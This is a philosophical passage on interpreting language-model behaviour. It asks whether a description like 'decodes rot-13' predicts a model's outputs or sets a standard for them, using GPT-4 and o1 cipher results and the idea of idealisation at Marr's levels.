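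When two descriptions predict different outputs, a pluralist can't say that both predictions are correct. This case needs a better description. The Bayesian account of McCoy and colleagues could predict 30 if the model's computation of the cipher were noisy enough. It takes its likelihood from the task and its prior from the training text, so it replaces the two simpler descriptions for predicting the output. The networks trained on regression problems were a similar case, since many of their outputs fell between those of two ideal predictors.

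"It decodes the cipher" is still useful as a standard for what the model should write, and by that standard the other 70 answers are wrong. The other description is useful for predicting what the model will write.

Someone might also defend the decoding description as an idealisation. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) discusses a network trained to realise a linguistic theory of syllables. The theory makes absolute distinctions, but in the network they became matters of degree. The paper suggests viewing the network either as a mixture of two traditions in linguistics, or as discrete at Marr's computational level and graded at the algorithmic level. On the second view, the theory describes the ideal that the network approximates, so the theory's absolute distinctions do not contradict the network's graded ones.

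This defence works only if the approximation is good. McClamrock points out that we can call a device an adder if it fails only on enormous numbers, but probably not if it fails on everything above 7. By that standard, "decodes rot-13" was a poor description of GPT-4 in 2023, because it failed on about half of even the likely sentences. The description fit o1 better, though still not well for unlikely sentences. There is no exact percentage at which an idealisation becomes acceptable, and whether it is acceptable may depend on what someone wants to use the model for.

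A pluralist therefore has to say in advance whether a description is a prediction or a standard. Otherwise, a defender could reinterpret every failed prediction as a standard the model didn't meet, and no result could count against any description.
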